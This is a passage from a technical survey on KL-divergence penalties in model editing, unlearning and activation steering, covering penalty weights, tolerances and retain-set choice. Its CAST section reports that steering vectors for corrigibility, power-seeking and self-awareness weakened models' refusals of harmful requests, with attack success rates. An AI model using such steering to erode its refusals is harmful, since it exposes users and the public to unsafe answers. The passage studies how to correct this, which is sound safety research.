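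The scale of the main loss matters as much as λ, because only the ratio of *g* to λ appears in the formula for *d*. Multiplying the main loss by 10 has the same effect as dividing λ by 10. Jeong and colleagues use penalty weights of 0.6 and 1.2 in their editing method. Their main loss falls by 1 for each unit increase in the new answer's log-odds, until that answer reaches a probability of 85%. Cross-entropy would fall by only about 0.15 per unit near that threshold, so the same penalty weights would preserve more if cross-entropy were the main loss.

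The size of *F* depends on the retain prompts. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, tried weights from 0.01 to 1 and computed the KL on the training data itself. A penalty on those prompts directly opposes the change that training is meant to produce, and it hindered a synthetic arithmetic task that required answers very different from the original model's. The same weight might have had little effect if the KL had been computed on unrelated prompts.

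A penalty weight chosen for one set of parameters also doesn't carry over to another. In the earlier example, freezing the second parameter would cut the gain at λ = 10 from 2.5 to 0.025. A steering vector and a rank-32 adapter differ in the same way, since the adapter has many more directions in which to lower the target loss. Rescaling the parameters makes no difference at the optimum, because *g* and *F* change together, but it does matter with weight decay or a fixed number of training steps.

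Meng and colleagues report a weight of 100 for ROME, while EasyEdit uses 0.0625 for the same method. Even the higher weight doesn't mean that ROME preserves more than a different method with a weight of 0.6. It would be more useful to report the KL divergence that remains after training, in nats per token position, along with the prompts, the order of the two distributions and the effect on the target.

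### What happens when researchers vary the weight

The weight of the KL penalty made almost no difference in one early sweep. Gupta, Mondal and colleagues (2023), in *Editing Common Sense in Transformers*, used a version of MEMIT to correct GPT-2 Large when it misjudged whether statements such as "soil absorbs oil" are plausible. They varied the weight on MEMIT's KL term from 0.001 to 1 and tested each value on 306 statements, 76 of which the model had misjudged before editing. The edits corrected between 86.8% and 93.4% of these mistakes, a difference of five statements. Accuracy on all 306 stayed between 90.9% and 92.8%, a difference of six.

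Neither measure rose or fell steadily with the weight. The best result came at 0.075, close to the default of 0.0625, but the margin could easily be noise. A thousandfold range of weights hardly affected the success of the edits, perhaps because success was already near its maximum. The weight may still have mattered for predictions on related statements that should have stayed the same, which the sweep didn't measure. When Gupta and colleagues measured these separately at the default weight, using the same kind of edit, only about half stayed the same.

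Sweeps in unlearning show a clearer trade-off. In *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility*, stronger regularisation generally raised utility and overlap with the correct answers on the retain set, but the model also reproduced more of the answers it was meant to forget. *Not Every Change Is Necessary* (2026) reports the same pattern for its own λ, with retention improving as forgetting weakened across most of the range tested.

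The learning rate complicates such sweeps. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) keeps the weight on the forget loss fixed and tunes the learning rate and the retain weight together. Raising the learning rate easily lowers accuracy on the forget set, but it often ruins the model. In the small-change calculation, the learning rate would affect only how quickly training reaches the optimum. Its large effect suggests that unlearning runs often don't end at that optimum, so a penalty weight tuned at one learning rate may not suit another.

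A sweep is still more informative than a single setting. For a given target and retain set, the small-change formulas give

$$\text{retain KL} = \frac{(\text{target gain})^2}{2\,g^T F^{-1} g}$$

λ doesn't appear in this equation. It selects a point on the curve, while *g* and *F* determine the curve itself. A method is better than another only if its curve is lower, and one point from each isn't enough to tell.

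### Setting a tolerance instead of a weight

A developer can also decide how much divergence is acceptable and let training find the weight. The problem is then to minimise the target loss while keeping the retain KL at or below a tolerance ε. For small changes, the weight that achieves this is

$$\lambda = \sqrt{\frac{g^T F^{-1} g}{2\varepsilon}}$$

In the two-parameter example, a tolerance of 0.126 nats gives λ = 10. If the developer multiplies the target loss by 10, the required weight rises to 100 at the same tolerance, and the solution stays the same. The developer therefore doesn't have to change the tolerance when rescaling the target loss. The tolerance's effect still depends on the retain prompts and on how the code averages the KL, and it doesn't limit changes in directions that leave the KL on those prompts unaffected.

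KnowledgeEditor used a margin on the KL in this way in 2021. Li and Kasneci apply the idea to steering vectors in a method they call CAST. They started with vectors for three behaviours, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), power-seeking and self-awareness, which they had built by averaging activations. These vectors weakened the models' refusals of harmful requests. CAST learns a unit vector **r**, removes the part of the steering vector **v** that lies along it, and stretches the result back to the original length:

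$$\tilde{v} = v - r\,(r^T v), \qquad v^* = \tilde{v}\,\frac{\|v\|}{\|\tilde{v}\|}$$

The three divergences described earlier serve as a safety loss on harmful prompts, an effect loss that measures the distance from the original vector's outputs, and a false-refusal loss on harmless prompts. CAST minimises the safety loss and puts a limit on the other two:

$$\min_r\; L_{\text{safety}} \quad \text{subject to} \quad L_{\text{effect}} \le \varepsilon_e, \quad L_{\text{false}} \le \varepsilon_f$$

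Each limit has its own weight, called a multiplier, which changes after every training step:

$$\lambda_e \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda_e + \eta\,(L_{\text{effect}} - \varepsilon_e)\big)$$

For Qwen2.5-7B, λ_e starts at 0.4, the step size η is 0.25 and the tolerance is 0.003. If the effect loss is 0.023, the multiplier rises to 0.405. If the loss is 0.001, the multiplier falls to 0.3995. The false-refusal multiplier follows the same rule, with a tolerance of zero. The false-refusal loss counts only refusal tokens and can be negative, so the limit forbids extra refusals but allows fewer.

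On Qwen2.5-14B, the multipliers behaved largely as intended. The effect loss started well within its limit, so its multiplier fell. Training then reduced some of the steering effect to improve safety until the loss approached the limit, and the multiplier rose again. False refusals started above their limit and took about 150 steps to come down.

Li and Kasneci tested the corrected vectors at twice the training strength on the two smaller models and at four times the training strength on Qwen2.5-14B. The attack success rate below is the share of harmful requests that got an unsafe answer, averaged over the three behaviours and seven kinds of attack. The last column compares the change in behaviour under the corrected vector with the change under the original one.

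| Model | No steering | Original vector | Corrected vector | Steering effect kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.5% | 35.0% | 15.7% | 104.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 9.0% | 26.8% | 7.5% | 87.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5% | 12.5% | 2.3% | 112.6% |

On both Qwen models, attacks succeeded less often with the corrected vector than without steering. This is possible because the safety loss also rewards refusals beyond the unsteered level. Removing a known refusal direction from the vector lowered the attack success rate on Qwen2.5-7B only from 35.0% to 33.6%, so most of the reduction came from learning which direction to remove.

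The penalty weakened the steering effect only slightly on average, but on Qwen2.5-14B the vectors kept only about 75% of their effect when they steered towards the behaviour. False refusals didn't increase on ordinary instructions, and they rose by at most 3.2 percentage points over the unsteered model on harmless prompts chosen to look suspicious.

Li and Kasneci also removed the limits one at a time. The next table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B with the corrigibility vector, as changes from the unsteered model. The behaviour score runs from 0 to 10, and the other two columns are in percentage points.

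| Version | Attack success | Behaviour score | False refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original vector | +18.4 | +1.68 | −1.8 |
| Both limits | +1.6 | +1.75 | −1.8 |
| Limit on effect only | +0.2 | +1.50 | +13.2 |
| Limit on false refusals only | −0.7 | −1.34 | +9.8 |
| No limits | −0.7 | −4.15 | +50.4 |

Without limits, the easiest way to reduce the safety loss was to make the model refuse about half of the harmless prompts, which also destroyed the steering effect. The two limits together prevented this, though attack success was about two points higher. In the fourth row, false refusals rose by 9.8 points even though their limit was still in place. That limit applies only to the probabilities of a few tokens at the start of an answer to the training prompts, and holding those steady evidently doesn't always prevent refusals elsewhere.

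### Choosing the tolerance

A tolerance is easier to interpret than a weight, but someone still has to choose it. Li and Kasneci picked the smallest value that restored safety to roughly the unsteered level. For the power-seeking vector on Qwen2.5-14B, they also tried three values. The original vector raised the behaviour score by 1.64 and attack success by 9.9 points.

| Effect tolerance | Behaviour score | Attack success |
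|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | +1.52 | −2.7 |
| 0.005 | +0.98 | −3.4 |
| 0.01 | +0.65 | −4.0 |

Almost all of the safety improvement came with the tightest tolerance. Loosening it tenfold lowered attack success by another 1.3 points but removed more than half of the remaining steering effect. The small-change formula predicts that a tenfold larger tolerance will give about three times the gain, so the safety benefit had evidently begun to level off. In this case, a developer would do well to start with a strict tolerance and loosen it only if necessary.

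How strict a tolerance is depends on the steering strength used in training. Li and Kasneci trained at a strength of 0.5 on Qwen2.5-7B and 0.25 on Qwen2.5-14B, with an effect tolerance of 0.003 for both. If the divergence grows with the square of the strength, a loss of 0.003 in training corresponds to about 0.012 at full strength on the smaller model and 0.048 on the larger one. This looser limit may be one reason the larger model lost more of its steering effect.

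CAST also replaces one kind of tuning with another. Li and Kasneci adjusted the step size and starting multipliers for each model to keep training stable, and the step size varied tenfold between models. The optimization problem is also non-convex, so the method can't guarantee finding the best direction or satisfying the limits exactly.

Some unlearning methods set a tolerance for the retain loss and adjust the penalty's multiplier during training. *Constrained Entropic Unlearning* (2025) raises the multiplier when the retain loss is above the tolerance and lowers it when the loss is below. *BLADE* (2026) reports that retain performance oscillates if the multiplier rises and falls at the same rate. When performance deteriorates, the multiplier rises until performance recovers, then drops far enough for the damage to return. *BLADE* therefore lets the multiplier fall much more slowly than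 it rises.

*BLADE* sets the tolerance as a fraction of the model's own average retain loss, so that the fraction doesn't have to be chosen again for every benchmark. This is useful when the retain loss is cross-entropy, which starts well above zero and varies from text to text. KL divergence from the original model starts at zero on any text, so a tolerance on it can be measured from zero.

If no solution can satisfy the tolerance, the violation never disappears and the multiplier grows at every step. *SAUL* (2026) warns that repeated violations can destabilise training in this way, and adds a term that keeps the multiplier from changing too much at once. *SAUL* also reverses the usual roles by always minimising the retain loss and constraining forgetting instead. Once the model has forgotten enough, the multiplier can fall to zero, which removes the pressure to forget.

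### Scaling a vector to a KL budget

A KL limit is also useful without training. A developer who builds a steering vector by averaging activations still has to choose its strength, and can pick the largest strength that keeps the KL divergence within the limit.

In *Activation Steering for Chain-of-Thought Compression*, Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram (2025) used a KL limit to choose the strength γ of a vector that shortens a model's written reasoning. They computed the vector by averaging the difference in activations between concise and verbose solutions to 50 problems, and required the original-to-modified KL to be at most 0.001 nats.

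Their calculation starts from the fact that the KL divergence is never more than a quarter of the squared length of the change in the logits. If the vector changes the logits by a length *a* per unit of strength, then for small changes

$$\tfrac{1}{4}\gamma^2 a^2 \le \varepsilon, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \gamma \le \frac{2\sqrt{\varepsilon}}{a}$$

With *a* = 0.2 and a budget of 0.001, the limit is 0.32. Because the logits don't respond in a perfectly straight line, the full bound includes a curvature constant *L*:

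$$\mathrm{KL} \le \tfrac{1}{4}a^2\gamma^2 + \tfrac{1}{4}La\gamma^3 + \tfrac{1}{16}L^2\gamma^4$$

If *L* is also 0.2, the method lowers the strength to 0.26.

On a set of competition mathematics problems, the vector cut the average length of a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model's reasoning from 3,984 tokens to 1,543, while accuracy went from 88.8% to 89.0%. When Azizi and colleagues increased the strength step by step, accuracy began to drop near the value their formula gave. This is encouraging, but it is a result from one model on one dataset, and they chose the budget of 0.001 themselves.

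The mathematical guarantee is weaker in practice because Azizi and colleagues estimate *a* as the median over 50 activations, so the vector has a larger effect than the formula assumes on about half of them. The bound can also be much too loose. For example, adding 0.01 to the logits of all 150,000 tokens in a vocabulary leaves every probability unchanged, but the bound allows a divergence of 3.75 nats.

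Measuring the divergence directly avoids both problems. *Neural Procedural Memory* (2026) tries several strengths and keeps the largest one whose next-token KL stays below a threshold. *SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) searches for the strength that gives an average KL between 0.09 and 0.11 nats over 16 tokens on neutral prompts. This is about 100 times the KL that Azizi and colleagues allow, which for small changes means a vector ten times as strong.

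Luo and colleagues compare vectors at the same KL budget because two vectors of the same length can disturb the output by very different amounts. In Qwen3-14B, a vector against sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user, shifted the model's preference between two answers by an average of 4.23 logits. Of 320 random vectors, 95% shifted it by less than 2.35, and none shifted it as much as the sycophancy vector. However, on at least 7 of the 128 test items, the sycophancy vector shifted the preference by 1.5 logits or more in the wrong direction.

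Scaling a vector changes only its length, while training with a penalty can also change its direction. In the two-parameter example, scaling the direction (1, 1) to a retain KL of 0.13 gives the change (0.25, 0.25) and a target gain of 0.5. Penalised training reached a gain of 2.5, five times as much, at the same retain KL. But on prompts outside the retain set, which the retain KL doesn't measure, the trained vector causes a divergence of 12.5 nats, fifty times the scaled vector's 0.25.

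## Which prompts should the retain set contain?

A preservation penalty limits only the damage that shows up on its retain prompts. The table gives one candidate prompt from each main kind of retain data for an edit that makes a model place the Space Needle in Paris.

| Retain data | Example prompt | Damage it can reveal | Damage it mostly misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| General text, such as WikiText (taken from Wikipedia articles) | "The river rises in the hills north of" | Broken grammar, repetition, loss of common knowledge | Errors about Seattle's other landmarks |
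| Instructions from many domains | "Write a short email declining a meeting" | Changes in tone, format or willingness to help | Errors about particular facts |
| Close neighbours of the target | "Pike Place Market is in downtown" | Spread to similar subjects | Changes to the Space Needle's other properties |
| Other prompts about the same subject | "The Space Needle was designed by" | Loss of the subject's other properties | Spread to other subjects |

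ROME's essence prompt, "Space Needle is a", belongs in the last row. The parallel examples from finance and other domains, which kept the bad advice confined to medicine, combine features of the middle two rows.

Random facts are an insensitive test of side effects, which is why KnowledgeEditor and MEND looked harmless on unrelated questions even though they damaged the model's knowledge of similar subjects. Meng and colleagues point to the huge space of possible facts from which such questions are drawn as the reason for this insensitivity.

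The same problem weakens a penalty. Suppose only one of 1,000 random retain prompts concerns a Seattle landmark. If the edit causes a KL divergence of 2 nats on that prompt and none on the others, the average is 0.002 nats, so a penalty with a typical weight would have little effect. With 20 such prompts in a set of 100, the average would be 0.4 nats.

Prompts can also be too close to the target. Suppose an edit changes the Space Needle's location to Paris. The original model might continue "From the top of the Space Needle you can see" with "Puget Sound", but a model that has fully learned the edit should mention Paris. A KL penalty on this prompt would preserve the old answer.

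The extreme case is a retain prompt that paraphrases the edit itself, so that the model gives "Paris" the same probability *q* on both prompts. If the original probability was *p*, and the target loss is cross-entropy, the total loss is lowest at

$$q = \frac{1+\lambda p}{1+\lambda}$$

With *p* at 1%, a penalty weight of 1 limits the new answer's probability to about 50%, and a weight of 10 limits it to 10%. Kaczér and colleagues met a milder version of this conflict when they computed the penalty on the training data.

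The most useful retain prompts are those where the intervention tends to change the model's output even though the correct answer hasn't changed. "Pike Place Market is in downtown" is probably one. Such prompts are harder to find in unlearning, where the forget set may cover a whole field and the boundary between what to forget and what to retain is less clear.

### What general text leaves exposed

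Many researchers combine general text with text closely related to the forget set. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* uses WikiText for both TOFU and WMDP, adding questions about other invented authors for TOFU and harmless academic texts for WMDP. A complete retain set would contain all the training data except the forget set, but developers often can't store or access that much data.

An overall average can hide damage to retained data close to the forget set. *Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement* (2026) scores this data separately from the rest. On the image dataset CIFAR-100, its unlearned classifier was 5.7 percentage points less accurate than a retrained one on the close data and 2.3 points less on the rest. On TinyImageNet, the gaps were 4.4 and 1.7 points.

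In *RA²*, Ling, Xiao and colleagues (2026) looked for similar damage in language models. They removed hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge from Zephyr-7B, using WikiText as the retain data. They then asked ordinary MMLU questions, alone or after a hazardous question from WMDP, and scored only the answer to the MMLU question. They averaged the results over ten runs.

| Model | Hazardous biology | MMLU alone | MMLU after a hazardous question |
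|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 63.7% | 58.1% | 55.9% |
| RMU | 28.6% | 56.5% | 29.5% |
| RMU with adversarial training | 30.6% | 57.5% | 24.5% |
| RA² | 29.8% | 56.6% | 42.2% |

RMU barely reduced accuracy on MMLU questions asked on their own, but accuracy fell close to chance when a hazardous question came first. In one example, the RMU model correctly named chlorophyll as the pigment that makes plants green, but produced gibberish when a preface to the same question mentioned biosecurity.

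The choice of WikiText can't be the whole explanation, because RA² used it too and did better. RA² pulls each activation on forget texts towards the most similar ones among 5,000 stored activations from retain texts, whereas RMU uses a random target. Both methods penalise changes to the activations on retain texts.

A heavier penalty on general text (WikiText) also helped on prompts near the forgotten topic. When Ling and colleagues lowered the penalty's weight from 260 to 80, accuracy on MMLU questions asked alone fell from 56.6% to 55.3%, but accuracy on those asked after a hazardous question fell from 43.0% to 29.3%. The penalty therefore gave some protection to prompts unlike WikiText, although this was barely visible in ordinary MMLU scores.

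### Changing only the retain prompts

*Which Retain Set Matters for LLM Unlearning?* (Chang and Lee, 2025) gives the most direct comparison of different kinds of neighbours. Chang and Lee made Llama-3-8B-Instruct forget ten famous people, using 150 questions, and built three sets of neighbours. For J. K. Rowling, one set would include other writers, such as Mark Twain, and another her associates, such as the actress Emma Watson. The third contained questions of the same form about someone else, such as "When was Nelson Mandela born?"

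Chang and Lee compared the form of two questions by replacing names, dates and titles with placeholders and counting the edits needed to turn one question into the other. They treated questions as having the same form if they were at least 75% similar. In the other two sets, every question was at most 40% similar to the forget questions.

Chang and Lee adjusted the learning rate and training time so that forgetting was about equal across runs. The table shows the share of its original score that the model kept on each set, averaged over four forget losses.

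| Retain set | Retain loss | Associates | Same profession | Same form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 42% | 43% | 34% |
| Same profession | KL | 41% | 38% | 36% |
| Associates | KL | 40% | 38% | 33% |
| Same form | KL | 46% | 46% | 42% |
| Same profession | Cross-entropy | 43% | 45% | 38% |
| Associates | Cross-entropy | 50% | 50% | 39% |
| Same form | Cross-entropy | 46% | 50% | 53% |

Without a retain set, performance dropped most on questions of the same form. These were also the only retain questions with which the KL penalty clearly helped. Applying the KL penalty to questions about people from the same profession, or about associates, left the model no better overall than no penalty. With cross-entropy, retaining questions about associates protected questions about other associates slightly better than retaining same-form questions did, but it protected same-form questions much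 less.

Even the best combination lost almost half the original score, so choosing better prompts didn't make these methods safe. Results also varied widely between forget losses, which the averages don't show. Training on "I don't know" answers destroyed most of the knowledge the model was supposed to keep, whichever retain set Chang and Lee used, as it did in the TOFU comparisons above.

Chang and Lee attribute the pattern to sentence structure, but questions with the same form usually also ask for the same kind of fact. For example, "When was X born?" always asks for a birth date. When they paraphrased the test questions, the same-form set still lost more of its score after gradient ascent (56%) than questions of a different form did (49%). This suggests that the kind of fact matters as well as the wording.

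The evidence from TOFU is weaker. Chang and Lee report that performance fell most on same-form questions there too, but the scores in their appendix contradict this. After gradient ascent, the model kept 65% of its score on same-form questions and 58% on questions about other authors. Each set had only 34 questions.

*Rethinking Benign Relearning* also supports the importance of form. It finds that later training on harmless data can bring forgotten content back, and data of similar form does this even when its topic is unrelated. The gradients and internal representations of such data align with those of the forgotten content. Retain prompts of the same form may therefore oppose forgetting as well as protect other knowledge. Chang and Lee would not have seen this as weaker forgetting, because they tuned every run to the same level of forgetting.

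These results suggest adding "The Gateway Arch is in downtown" to the retain set for the Space Needle edit. A set limited to Seattle would leave it out, because the Arch is in St. Louis. A rank-one edit may not affect prompts with the same sentence form as unlearning does, since ROME changes only one matrix and stores the new value under the subject's own key.

### How many examples are enough?

A large retain set may help because it covers more kinds of prompts or because it provides more training. To study the effect of size, Ling and colleagues cut their 500 WikiText examples to as few as 25, repeating the smaller sets so that every run processed the same number of examples.

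| Distinct examples | MMLU alone | MMLU after a hazardous question | MMLU with forget-related text inserted | MMLU after a harmful biology cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 56.6% | 41.8% | 56.7% | 56.3% |
| 250 | 52.9% | 44.2% | 53.2% | 48.4% |
| 100 | 55.9% | 52.0% | 58.3% | 53.1% |
| 50 | 54.9% | 50.1% | 57.4% | 50.0% |
| 25 | 56.0% | 51.8% | 58.1% | 48.4% |

The MMLU score was almost as high with 25 examples as with 500, and it was lowest with 250, so the differences are probably due more to chance than to the number of examples. Twenty-five passages can also contain a lot of data. If each has 500 tokens, they provide 12,500 positions at which to compare the two models, far more than 25 short questions would.

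The results in the other columns changed by different amounts. Accuracy after a hazardous question rose by ten points, which might mean the model had forgotten less. Ling and colleagues don't report forgetting for these runs, but they saw a similar pattern in another test, in which they stopped updating the stored activations. Accuracy after a hazardous question rose from 43.0% to 49.5%, and accuracy on hazardous biology rose from 29.3% to 41.2%.

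Accuracy after a harmful biology cue fell by almost eight points, but every score in that column is a multiple of 1/64, so the test probably has 64 questions and the fall amounts to five of them. These results suggest that a small sample of general text can preserve general ability, but they don't show that 25 examples would be enough for a KL penalty or a set of neighbours.

Size and coverage are harder to separate in the experiments that Bushipaka, Passaro and Cucinotta (2025) report in *Standard vs. Modular Sampling*. They made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct forget 20 little-known people, using 98 questions. Direct neighbours were facts linked to a person, such as facts about Florence for the historian Benedetto Varchi, who was born there. Indirect neighbours were people in the same profession. Every retain set also included 293 general questions.

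The table lists the forgetting score and then the utility score, both from 0 to 1. Before unlearning, forgetting was 0.30 and utility was 0.73. The test questions covered both kinds of neighbours and general knowledge.

| Retain set | Questions | Gradient difference | NPO | Preference for refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct neighbours | 657 | 0.96 / 0.34 | 0.71 / 0.69 | 0.57 / 0.76 |
| Indirect neighbours | 1,437 | 0.89 / 0.65 | 0.60 / 0.78 | 0.71 / 0.77 |
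| Both | 1,801 | 0.97 / 0.65 | 0.63 / 0.78 | 0.70 / 0.80 |

Using both kinds of neighbours worked about as well as using indirect neighbours alone, or slightly better. Direct neighbours alone protected utility least, especially with gradient difference. But the larger sets also meant more training, because each epoch covered the whole retain set and reused forget questions to match its size. Each forget question therefore appeared about 7 times with the smallest set and 18 times with the largest.

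A retain set with equal numbers of direct and indirect neighbours reduces the imbalance in size, but it showed no consistent advantage. With gradient difference, utility was 0.55, between the results for direct and indirect neighbours alone. With refusals, it was 0.79, slightly higher than either. The experiments therefore only weakly support using varied neighbours.

Another apparent effect of size arose mainly because training stopped too soon. A common shortcut uses only as many retain questions per epoch as there are forget questions, in this case 98. With this shortcut, forgetting scores were between 0.32 and 0.37 after four epochs, hardly above the starting point. When Bushipaka and colleagues continued the refusal method for 100 epochs, drawing new retain questions each time, its forgetting score reached 0.79 and its utility score 0.78.

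The way questions were paired in each batch also affected the results, even with the same data. When each batch matched a person's forget questions with retain questions about that person's own neighbours, the refusal method's forgetting score rose from 0.70 to 0.82 and its utility barely changed. With gradient difference, this pairing raised utility from 0.65 to 0.70 but lowered the forgetting score from 0.97 to 0.89.

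### Choosing examples by their gradients

*GRACE* (Bushipaka, D'Angelo and colleagues, 2026) uses gradients to choose texts from a large, mixed collection that has no labels marking neighbours. It averages the loss gradients of a few examples of the unwanted output to get a forget direction, *g*_f. Texts whose gradients align with this direction become candidates for the forget set.

For each remaining text *x* with gradient *g*_x, GRACE removes the part that lies along the forget direction:

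$$g_x^{\perp} = g_x - \frac{g_x \cdot g_f}{\|g_f\|^2}\,g_f$$

If *g*_f is (1, 0) and *g*_x is (3, 4), the result is (0, 4). GRACE then groups the texts by their remaining gradients and picks ten from each group that together approximate the group's average. The aim is to cover many kinds of text without working against forgetting.

The drawback of this step is that GRACE ignores the immediate damage that forgetting does to *x* when it selects retain texts. That damage depends on the dot product *g*_x · *g*_f, which comes entirely from the 3 in the example, the part this step removes. Skipping the step, and so keeping the conflicting examples, slightly raised utility with SimNPO but lowered the forgetting score from 0.95 to 0.91 on biology and from 0.96 to 0.93 on Harry Potter text.

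Bushipaka and colleagues compared GRACE with two selectors that pick the retain examples least similar to the forget material. One compares text embeddings, and the other, RASLIK, compares gradients. One test placed 100 Harry Potter examples among about 15,000 general instructions, and another placed 200 biosecurity examples among 20,000 medical ones. GRACE selected 100 retain examples in the first test and 200 in the second.

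Across two models and four unlearning methods, average utility was 0.39 with GRACE, 0.35 with embeddings and 0.31 with RASLIK. GRACE scored highest in six of the eight combinations, though some margins were much smaller than the variation between runs. The largest gain was with gradient difference on Llama-3.1-8B, where utility was 0.30 with RASLIK and 0.46 with GRACE. For each unlearning method, average forgetting differed by at most 0.012 between selectors.

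GRACE also selects the forget set, so these gains don't come from the retain set alone. With SimNPO on Llama, average utility was 0.46 when RASLIK chose both sets, 0.50 when GRACE chose the retain set and RASLIK the forget set, and 0.525 when GRACE chose both. The retain set therefore accounts for perhaps 0.04 of the 0.065 gain in this one setting. The result supports choosing representative examples over the most distant ones, but it doesn't isolate the value of close neighbours.

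### Can a developer do without a retain set?

Suitable retain data may be expensive or unavailable. *CURaTE* (2026) counts 6,594 retain examples for experiments on four benchmarks, including 3,800 for TOFU, and argues that collecting such data delays urgent removals. Gao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *On Large Language Model Continual Unlearning*, note that a developer may also lose access to the original training data when licences expire or privacy rules change. They warn that an incomplete retain set leaves the knowledge it omits unprotected, and that the losses add up over repeated removal requests.

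The only retain data available may also come from the wrong field. *Reliable Unlearning Harmful Information in LLMs with Metamorphosis Representation Projection* (2025) simulates this by training with retain data from either language science or social science and testing on the other. Its method averaged 0.814 on an overall performance score after four successive removals, compared with 0.693 for the best competing method. This kind of comparison can show that one method works better than another with mismatched data, but not how much the mismatch itself lowers performance.

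Gao and colleagues avoid retain data by leaving the original model unchanged. They train an adapter to refuse or give random answers on the forget data, and a separate detector to score how closely each new prompt resembles that data. The score determines how strongly the adapter acts. Performance on other prompts then depends on the detector, as it depended on Llama Guard 2 when Stickland and colleagues steered only the requests it flagged as unsafe.

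*SHRED* (Hu, Rostami and colleagues, 2026) changes the model itself but takes the preservation signal from the forget texts. A sentence such as "Rajeev Majumdar was born on June 9, 1951" contains a private date, but also ordinary grammar that the model should keep. SHRED ranks the positions in each text by the probability that the original model gives to the actual next token. By default, it selects the half with the lowest probabilities as the positions to forget. These usually include names, dates and other specific details.

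At each position to be forgotten, SHRED removes the actual token from the original distribution and rescales the rest. If the toy distribution is (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and the text continues with the first token, the new target is (0, 0.67, 0.33). A stricter version also removes the most likely alternatives so the model can't easily paraphrase the answer. The target at every other position is the original distribution. Training minimises the KL divergence from these targets to the modified model, computed over the most likely remaining tokens.

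On TOFU, SHRED lowered the average probability of the forgotten answers to 0.055, with a utility of 0.637. The probability was 0.294 and the utility 0.557 for NPO with retain data, compared with 0.000 and 0.625 for gradient difference. On the MUSE books, SHRED scored 0.237 on forgotten knowledge and 0.519 on retained knowledge. SimNPO with retain data was slightly worse on both, scoring 0.298 and 0.512.

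SHRED didn't outperform other methods on every benchmark. On RWKU, a benchmark about real people, a cross-entropy method with retain data removed slightly more of the target knowledge and scored 58.2 on utility, compared with 56.5 for SHRED. On the MUSE news articles, SHRED lowered the retained-knowledge score from 0.552 to 0.389.

Hu and colleagues also split TOFU's utility score into its parts. The first three rows show the average probability of the correct answer after unlearning 10% of the authors.

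| Measure | Original model | Gradient difference with retain data | SHRED |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other invented authors | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.74 |
| Real authors | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.25 |
| World facts | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.11 |
| Overall utility | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.66 |

SHRED lost a quarter of the probability on the closest neighbours, but its overall utility was still higher than the original model's. This is because training on the invented authors had made the model worse at real-world questions, and SHRED partly reversed that. An average over all three groups therefore does not show the damage that a set of neighbours is meant to prevent.

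The loss is unsurprising because the positions SHRED preserves all come from texts about the forgotten authors. Training on them can preserve the phrase "was born on", but they contain no facts about anyone else. A next experiment could keep SHRED's targets, add a KL penalty on a few questions about other authors, and test how many such questions are needed to recover the lost quarter.

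## Where should the divergence be measured?

After choosing the retain prompts, a developer still has to decide what to compare on them. ROME's formula compares two models only after "Space Needle is a", and CAST compares only the probabilities of a few refusal words. KLOD, an editing method from Jeong and colleagues, needs no separate retain prompts. It compares the models at every position in the edit's text, but leaves out the one probability that the edit should change.

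### Leaving out the new answer

Take the edit text "The Space Needle is in downtown Paris". The model predicts the new answer at the position of "downtown", which makes this a target position. At the earlier positions it predicts "Needle", "is" and so on, and these are prefix positions. KLOD trains a single MLP matrix on the loss

$$L = L_{\text{odds}} + \lambda_{\text{nt}} L_{\text{nt}} + \lambda_{\text{prefix}} L_{\text{prefix}}$$

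The first term makes the edit. If *p* is the probability of "Paris" at the target position, then

$$L_{\text{odds}} = \max\left(0,\; \log\frac{0.85}{0.15} - \log\frac{p}{1-p}\right)$$

This is a hinge loss, which falls in a straight line to zero and stays there. If "Paris" starts at 1%, the loss starts at 6.33. It falls by 1 for each unit increase in the log-odds of "Paris" and reaches zero at 85%, where it stops pushing the probability up. If an answer has several tokens, each target position has its own hinge.

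Raising "Paris" has to lower something else. Suppose its probability rises from 0.01 to 0.85 and all the other tokens keep their ratios to one another, which is as clean as an edit can be. The full original-to-modified KL is still

0.01 ln(0.01/0.85) + 0.99 ln(0.99/0.15) = −0.04 + 1.87 ≈ 1.82.

KLOD therefore removes "Paris" from the vocabulary at this position, rescales the remaining probabilities in each model so that they sum to 1, and computes the KL between the results. For the clean edit, this target-excluded KL is 0. The two quantities are related by

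$$\mathrm{KL}(p_0 \,\|\, p) = \left[p_0(a)\log\frac{p_0(a)}{p(a)} + (1-p_0(a))\log\frac{1-p_0(a)}{1-p(a)}\right] + (1-p_0(a))\,\mathrm{KL}(q_0 \,\|\, q)$$

where *a* is the new answer and *q*₀ and *q* are the rescaled distributions. The bracket depends only on how far the new answer has risen. *L*_nt keeps the KL between *q*₀ and *q* and drops the bracket. At prefix positions the edit shouldn't change any probability, so *L*_prefix is the full KL.

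Without *L*_nt, nothing in the training loss preserves the ratios between the other tokens' probabilities. Cross-entropy and the hinge both lower those tokens' logits in proportion to their current probabilities. If the alternatives to "Paris" share the remaining probability as 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, a step that lowers their logits by 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 changes the shares to about 0.58, 0.27 and 0.15. The leading alternative loses share to the other two, although the edit doesn't specify any change among them.

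### Which term does the work?

Jeong and colleagues put 3,000 CounterFact edits into one matrix of Llama3-8B-Instruct, training on shuffled batches of 100 for 25 epochs. They set λ_nt to 0.6 and λ_prefix to 1.2, then removed or replaced one part of the loss at a time. All scores below are percentages. They score locality token by token and measure general ability as the average over five standard tests, which is 62.1 for the unedited model.

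| Loss | Paraphrases | Locality | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| KLOD | 47.4 | 44.75 | 60.8 |
| No prefix term | 52.1 | 41.30 | 60.7 |
| No prefix term, full KL at target positions | 53.7 | 32.90 | 57.7 |
| No target-excluded term | 52.7 | 9.15 | 60.8 |
| Hinge alone | 61.7 | 2.02 | 44.2 |
| Plain cross-entropy | 55.8 | 1.87 | 41.9 |

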